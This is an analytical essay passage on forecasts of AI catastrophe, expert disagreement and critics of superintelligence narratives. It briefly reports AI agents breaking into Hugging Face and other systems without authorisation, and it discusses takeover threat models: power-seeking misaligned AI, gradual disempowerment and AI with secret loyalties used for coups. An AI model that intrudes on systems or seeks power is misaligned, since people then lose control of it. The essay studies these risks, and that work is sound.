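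| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2050 that an AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 1% | 5% |
| The same by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| American life expectancy in 2100 (79 in 2023) | 85 | 95 |
| Deaths in 2050 from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria (2.5 million in 2023) | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |

Rapid progress raises both the danger and the benefits, so people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can disagree about both the utopian and dystopian accounts. The expected benefits fall well short of utopia. A lifespan of 95 is far below Amodei's 150, and the median expert expected rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, with only a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. The panel expected people's satisfaction with their lives to hardly change, however AI developed.

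The 10% figure also includes catastrophes short of extinction, such as one that killed a fifth of humanity, even if the survivors rebuilt everything. It leaves out a permanent takeover that killed no one.

The definition of catastrophe can greatly change the estimate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of these a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed, where catastrophic could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. The institute's experts gave much lower estimates on a similar question. They put the chance that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%, with only a quarter of that chance falling before 2031. One reason for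 the difference may be that the 24 risks include slow harms such as inequality, which can easily cost $100 billion without any single event.

Even the Forecasting Research Institute misdescribed one of its own results. It had asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which its report first presented as the probability of rapid progress. The two are different, because someone certain that 23% of panellists would say so would be almost certain that most would not. Readers objected in the comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), and the institute corrected the wording.

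### Personal estimates

Some specialists give much higher estimates than any panel. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects three from current and former researchers at AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments did not regulate AI and companies did not agree to slow down.

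People often call such figures "p(doom)", short for probability of doom. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), they run from zero for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Yudkowsky. But people mean different things by "doom". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), in a passage on the risk of extinction, quotes an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks. Asked whether he was optimistic that people could find a way forward that was good for humanity, he answered, "I'm kind of 50-50 on that." But the future could fail to be good for humanity without anybody going extinct. The same work quotes Amodei's range of 10% to 25%, which covers anything going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, including what people and governments might do with AI.

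Asking AI models instead of people doesn't solve the problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the first of the three extinction questions. Models learn from what people write, including surveys like these, so their answers are closer to a repetition of existing opinions than to 241 new ones.

### Whether a good record settles it

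In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, and specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared accuracy on 38 other questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well, so the comparison doesn't show whose estimate to trust.

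People who worry about AI still seem able to judge its progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a group in which three-quarters put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%. The group's median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research were mostly accurate. But people who predict benchmark scores well could still be wrong about what a superintelligence would do.

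The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Even reaching 2100 without one would do little to settle the disagreement. The sceptics gave that outcome a 99.88% chance and the worried group gave it 80%, so it would favour the sceptics by a factor of only about 1.25.

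### Field's survey of what experts know

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether sceptics doubt existential risk from AI because they have not heard the arguments for it. His 111 participants had experience or graduate training in machine learning, and two-thirds were academics. About a tenth of the people he emailed replied.

Only 21% of Field's respondents said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The survey's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" it, which doesn't match the detailed results.) Field found two clusters of belief, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an agent people might fail to control. Respondents who knew the safety terms leaned towards the second view. For example, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising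 AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

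The link could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship on AI safety, which also paid for the survey, and a few such people can produce a correlation by themselves. Knowing a theory's vocabulary also doesn't make the theory true. For example, people who can explain what it means for Mercury to be in retrograde are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology. A sceptic could use Field's method against the most worried respondents, who knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

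About half of the survey's respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most did not know the term for this argument. 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% said such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

### Carlsmith's six steps

To make his estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2070 easier to check, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the route to it into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the six together. The steps below follow Thorstad's statement of the argument. Each of the last three columns replaces two of Carlsmith's numbers with invented ones.

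| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Powerful AI almost certain | Alignment and control harder | Alignment and control easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents become possible and affordable | 0.65 | **0.95** | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | **0.95** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.80** | **0.10** |
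| Some misaligned ones seek power over people in high-impact ways | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| This grows until humanity as a whole loses power | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.80** | **0.10** |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | 5% | 9% | 21% | 0.3% |

Progress since 2021 has made the first two steps much harder to doubt. Raising their probabilities nearly doubles the result, even with the steps about AI systems' goals unchanged. The larger differences come from the third and fifth steps, where the evidence is thinnest. Thorstad's criticism of instrumental convergence applies mainly to the third and fourth. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

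Yudkowsky objects to this kind of calculation in general and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost any claim looks unlikely if someone divides it into enough steps, because people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 1. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One mistake is to treat the stages as independent, when a candidate who survives the first three has shown that he is stronger than he looked.

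Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, which protects against that mistake if he really imagined the earlier steps coming true before judging the later ones. Another check is to break the opposite claim into steps. Someone who gives 80% to each of six steps towards catastrophe gets a 26% chance of catastrophe. If the same person gives 80% to each of six things that must go right for humanity to survive, the chance of survival is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. When the two methods disagree this much, the person does not yet have a settled estimate. Some routes to catastrophe may also skip some of Carlsmith's steps, so multiplying his probabilities does not give the total risk from AI.

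### What the public thinks

Members of the public are less hopeful about AI than experts are, but they also think an AI disaster is less likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The public gave a 35% chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, while experts gave a 62% chance.

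These answers are consistent with each other if the public expects less of AI overall. The institute also used a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, on which electricity scores 8. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 was 8.06 and the public's was 7.25. Both pictures of superintelligence assume extremely powerful machines, so someone who doubts that such machines will exist has less reason to believe either picture.

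*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject at Harvard. Before the event began, their average answer to a slightly altered version of the 2023 extinction question was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%.

### Experiments with hopeful and fearful stories

Critics of the extinction story often say it distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce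 their concern about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one thing means worrying less about another. It is weaker evidence about politics, because the experiments did not measure how governments or newspapers divide their time, and a parliament can't debate two bills at once as easily as a reader can worry about two things.

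Field had his experts each read one of four longer passages, chosen at random: Russell on alignment, an older warning about technology in general, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, one might expect a larger rise. But the passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

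### The dispute over "doomerism"

A frightening story might also persuade people at first and turn them against the cause later. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei says this happened to the case for AI safety. He uses "doomerism" to mean the belief that disaster is inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". He says some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks a backlash was bound to follow, and says that by 2025 and 2026 AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions.

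Thezvi calls this account false. He blames the backlash mainly on "a coordinated effort by power and economic interests", and names the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as an architect of much of it. He adds that warnings lose force when years pass without a disaster, as warnings about nuclear war did.

Amodei presents his account of who rose to the top as an impression. He has watched the debate from close by, but he also runs an AI company and has an interest in appearing as the reasonable man between two extremes, which is one of thezvi's complaints. Thezvi gives the example of Andreessen calling AI the "Philosopher's Stone", which shows that enthusiasts use religious language too, but not that they changed any politician's mind. Thezvi also concedes that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development was a mistake, and that several proposed laws would have covered models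 that were too small. These concessions give some support to Amodei's complaint about overreach.

The experiments provide only limited evidence about Amodei's theory. Hoes and Gilardi found that alarming headlines raised concern, whereas a simple version of the theory would predict that they put readers off. But a backlash might take years and involve politicians more than ordinary readers. In Amodei's favour, one of Field's respondents dismissed the passage he had read as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

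Researchers could get better evidence by following individual politicians over time to see whether they changed their positions after meeting lobbyists, after reading alarming claims or after neither. The two explanations could both be true, because a lobbyist who wants to discredit a cause will naturally quote its most extreme supporters.

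## Critics who reject both pictures

Amodei and thezvi disagree about how people should talk about dangerous superintelligence, but both expect machines powerful enough to make either picture come true. Other critics say both pictures rest on the mistaken assumptions that intelligence is a single quantity, that enough of it brings almost unlimited power, and that its arrival is inevitable. Anyone who rejects these assumptions has little reason either to expect superintelligence to cure ageing or to fear the paperclip maximiser.

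Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and essayist, gave an early version of this criticism in a talk in Zagreb, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He began with the physicists who worried in 1945 that an atomic bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. He said they could trust their calculation because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. He then listed six premises that he thought Bostrom's 2014 book needed. These were that minds exist, that brains are ordinary matter, that much smarter minds are possible, that computers can still become far smaller and faster, that an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, and that it would want to improve itself.

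Cegłowski thought people could reasonably distrust such an argument before finding the faulty premise, just as they would distrust a stranger with a careful proof that a spaceship was coming to collect them. But the worry about nitrogen sounded just as bizarre, and physicists settled it by calculating. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for superintelligence because we know no comparable laws about how minds behave, and that ignorance doesn't favour either side.

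### Whether intelligence is one quantity

James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), traces the first assumption to the 1950s, when Alan Turing proposed calling a machine intelligent if it could pass for a person in a written conversation. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, says this turned intelligence into something people could measure and rank, and that machines could therefore exceed. He prefers to think of intelligence as an ability that depends on a body and a particular setting. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) range from human-level thinking to a new form of life.

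Bostrom's definition does not need a single scale, though. A machine that outperforms the best people in all of a hundred fields ranks above them however the fields are weighted, but if it is better in 60 and worse in 40, the ranking depends on the weights. Today's AI is uneven in this way, since it can prove theorems that mathematicians failed to prove for over a century but loses money selling funeral programmes.

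In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) thinks the remaining dispute is about whether AI will go on gaining abilities until it can do everything people can. The blogger sees no reason why it can't, because companies can pay people to record themselves doing any task and then train AI on the recordings. That could work for folding laundry, but it is harder to record someone judging which scientific problem is worth ten years of their life.

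### Whether intelligence brings power

Cegłowski pointed out that Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus in the 1930s. But people do get cats to the vet, using doors, thick gloves and help from other people. And hunters helped to wipe out the small emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island in the early nineteenth century without planning to. Intelligence has given people a great deal of power over other species, even though it does not guarantee success in every case.

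In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) goes further than Amodei on the limits that no intelligence can pass. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are like predicting the weather a year ahead, and that people already do them nearly as well as any intelligence could. In most other tasks, he says, people are held back by a lack of knowledge and tools rather than by their intelligence, and AI is one of those tools. He therefore expects people who use AI to compete with AI acting alone, and thinks the people can win.

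Chess is a discouraging example. For some years after computers overtook grandmasters, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but chess programs are now so strong that the person adds almost nothing. Narayanan could reply that few jobs are as self-contained as chess, and that people decide what the work is for.

Physical and institutional limits also slow the benefits in the utopian picture more than the harms in the dystopian one. A new drug needs trials, regulatory approval and willing patients, none of which an attacker needs. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where no one had agreed to adopt them. The physicist Michael Nielsen similarly says in *Which Future?* (2026) that AI could discover new threats at the speed of research, while protection against them often depends on institutions, which change slowly.

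### Whether it is inevitable, and who gains from saying so

O'Sullivan's main complaint is political. He thinks both stories give authority to the people building AI. Warnings of catastrophe make the companies look like indispensable guardians, and promises of abundance justify enormous investment. If AGI is coming anyway, there seems little point in asking whether anyone should build it. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) describes a recent example. In September, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would rather call AI "super intelligence", and that whoever wins it wins.

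O'Sullivan's best evidence comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company cared about profit and never about saving humanity. The episode shows that the board could not control the company, which should worry people who believe in the danger even more than people who don't. It does not show that the warnings were insincere, let alone false.

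He also observes that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the last century. That is a good reason to distrust confident dates. Recent forecasts have sometimes been wrong in the other direction, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

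In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile P. Torres trace both the hopes and the fears about superintelligence to the family of movements that the acronym names: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and share its ambition to produce superior beings. The history of the paperclip example partly supports them, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky belonged to the Extropians, and Bostrom described both the utopian and the dystopian outcome in one paper. An essay from the Social Science Research Council compares accounts of an AI apocalypse to millenarianism, the belief that a cataclysm will come before a utopian age.

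An idea's ancestry is a poor guide to whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed statistical regression, which works regardless of what he hoped to do with it. Gebru and Torres's stronger argument, which does not depend on history, is that engineers can test a system built for a definite purpose but not one that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and should not do. Many people who fear superintelligence would agree.

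A motive for telling a story does not make the story false either. Drug companies profit from saying that vaccines work, and vaccines do work. A motive is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it. Some of the most alarming warnings come from Yudkowsky and Soares, who want nobody to build superintelligence, so they can hardly be trying to win authority for the people building it. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also leaves open whether anyone will.

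The critics have a stronger case against inevitability. Nielsen argues that there are so many possible technologies that people will never invent most of them, so it matters which ones they pursue. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, reject the idea that AI has an inner logic that favours replacing workers, and say developers could aim to help people work together instead. Developers could do this, but several rich companies are already aiming at superintelligence, and each can cite the others as a reason not to stop.

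O'Sullivan wants developers to have to demonstrate safety before deployment, and countries to agree on limits to the most dangerous research. People who fear extinction often propose much the same measures. They disagree with him more about the future than about what governments should do now.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative to both pictures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word does not mean trivial. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as people turn inventions into products and reorganise their work around them, and they think people can remain in control throughout. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They oppose drastic measures against it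 and would rather make society more resilient to accidents and attacks.

In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies build products, people start to use them, and organisations change how they work. He says the last stage has hardly begun even in software, where people adopted AI early. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job, and that AI has not shortened the rest. On that estimate, even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast.

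He also thinks companies have good reason to hesitate. A score of 70% could mean that an agent always succeeds at 70% of tasks, or that it has a 30% chance of failing at any task. A company can give the consistent agent the tasks it does well, but the erratic one would complete a ten-task job less than 3% of the time. Narayanan's team found that accuracy rose dramatically across about two years of leading models, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

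Unreliability protects people less against an attacker, because an attacker can keep trying. If each break-in attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of 30 attempts will work.

The advances of 2026 have not led Narayanan and Kapoor to abandon their view. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to go on improving quickly, but say that the speed of change in people and organisations will limit its effects. Some of the claims in their account are about what AI can do, and others are about what people will do with it:

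| Claim | What it concerns | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In many tasks, people are already near the limit of what is possible | Capability | False of mathematics; plausible for long-range weather forecasts |
| AI is much worse at open-ended tasks than at ones with checkable answers | Capability | Mostly supported |
| Reliability improves more slowly than accuracy | Capability | Supported by the team's own measurements |
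| Organisations will take decades to adapt | Adoption | Too early to tell |
| People can keep control without drastic measures | Both | Doubtful after the summer's break-ins, though people did regain control |

Progress in mathematics has done the most to weaken the critics' claims about capability. In his July keynote, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great moments of insight in science, though he allowed for exceptions in narrow fields. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had got Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The title mocks the phrase "stochastic parrots", which a 2021 paper co-written by Gebru used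 for language models that string words together without understanding them.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight, and that AI's proofs do not. Mathematicians may well agree, because they want to know why a theorem is true. But the objection does not make the machines any less capable, since a weapon designed by an AI would still work even if nobody understood it.

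Narayanan can reply that a proof is the clearest example of a checkable task. Yudkowsky draws a darker conclusion from this, expecting the methods behind the proof to work on anything people can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself. The main question is therefore how much of AI research is checkable. Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Narayanan expects self-improvement to make AI faster and more efficient before it makes AI more creative.

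After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told new supporters in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a single product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. By the same reasoning, one proof should not refute a theory about how organisations adapt. But AI solved hundreds of open problems in the autumn of 2026, which is much better evidence about capability than one release.

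Narayanan also makes an exception to the theory for a break with the past, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. Utopian and dystopian writers mostly expect such a break, so slow adoption so far does not refute them. Even people who doubt that a break is close do not rule it out. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, puts the chance above 50%.

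*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, attributes their essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. This is no better than dismissing warnings of extinction because AI companies benefit from them.

### The corporation as a paperclip maximiser

Some critics think the paperclip story describes something that already exists. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made this argument in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He began with Elon Musk's version of the story, in which an AI told to pick strawberries covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that such a machine, which pursues one goal and ignores the harm to everyone else, behaves like a company in an unregulated market. He suggested that technologists imagine superintelligence this way because their own companies work this way.

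The same year, Rhizome's reviewer called the thought experiment "a horror story about accumulation". Players of *Universal Paperclips* have to learn to value making paperclips over making money, but either way they are trying to increase a number. The reviewer complained that Bostrom criticises the race to build AI but not the economic system behind it. The technology writer Nicholas Carr reverses the story in *Is AI the Paperclip?*, where AI is the thing people make without limit, using ever more money, land and electricity.

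The comparison is good in several ways. A company can judge itself by one number, and may treat pollution or injury as someone else's problem. It can gather resources, lobby against rules that would restrain it, and replace employees who object, all without anyone involved hating anyone. *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026) introduces the views of the political scientist Henry Farrell, who compares AI to markets and bureaucracies because they also work with simplified pictures of a complicated society. A price, for example, leaves out most of what people care about, as a count of paperclips does.

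But a company has weaknesses that the paperclip maximiser lacks. A company stops making paperclips when the next one would sell for less than it costs to make. It may then move on to staples, since profit has no upper limit, but it still needs customers. It also needs workers, who can strike, resign or report it to the police. Governments can fine it, break it up or close it. It can make decisions only as fast as its staff and computers allow, and its aims can change when its owners change theirs.

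Chiang's comparison also doesn't show that fear of AI is misplaced. A danger may be real even if people imagine it because they have seen something like it. If societies struggle to control companies, which depend on people and consist of them, they may find machines that do neither harder to control.

The economist Glen Weyl rejects the choice between salvation and destruction for a related reason. According to Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because people acting together can do what no individual can. Bostrom's definition excludes such groups, since they are not single intellects. Weyl's point is more useful as advice to AI designers, who he thinks make AI dangerous and unproductive when they separate it from people.

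### Losing control without a single-minded machine

People could lose political power once governments no longer depended on their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, describes this as one part of a wider process in which AI also replaces officials and soldiers, and produces more of the news, art and companionship that shape what people want. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because people with less economic power have less political influence to protect the power they have left.

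People could lose control of most business decisions without any AI planning a takeover. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One keeps people in charge and grows by 10% a year, while the other hands its decisions to AI and grows by 20%. After 20 years, the company run by people has about 15% of their combined business. Its managers might all prefer a world in which people made the decisions, but none could bring it about alone.

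An optimist could answer that AI systems that really served their users would warn them about this and help them agree on rules. That might work, and people already use laws to stop companies from competing in harmful ways, such as by employing children. But the laws would have to be passed while voters still had enough influence to pass them, and countries would have to trust each other not to gain an advantage by ignoring the rules.

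Power could also pass quickly to a few people, a danger that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, a coup collapsed after troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI soldiers and administrators might obey whoever controlled them. Davidson and his co-authors also warn that someone could build secret loyalties into systems that a whole government uses, or keep the most capable AI for themselves.

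Nielsen worries about a different kind of concentrated power, because research by advanced AI might uncover cheap and simple ways for anyone to cause enormous destruction. He considers a rogue superintelligence a special case of this danger, and complains that AI companies train many people to prevent that case while neglecting the rest. He compares making a powerful AI safe to making matches safe, which does less to protect societies from fire than building materials, inspections and alarms do. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on such protections by 2014.

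Narayanan makes a similar complaint about the paperclip maximiser. When people ask whether an AI that owns companies and hires and fires workers might become one, he replies that a world with such an AI is already dystopian, whether or not the AI is aligned.

These complaints do not show that the paperclip story has crowded out other fears. Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect among ordinary readers, and people who worry about misaligned AI have written about many of those other fears. Bostrom himself warned in 2003 that a superintelligence's creators might build it to serve only themselves.

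The complaint is stronger when the remedy for one danger makes another worse. An AI that always obeyed its owner would not turn the world into paperclips against the owner's wishes, but it would also help its owner stage a coup. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. They also want developers to let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties.
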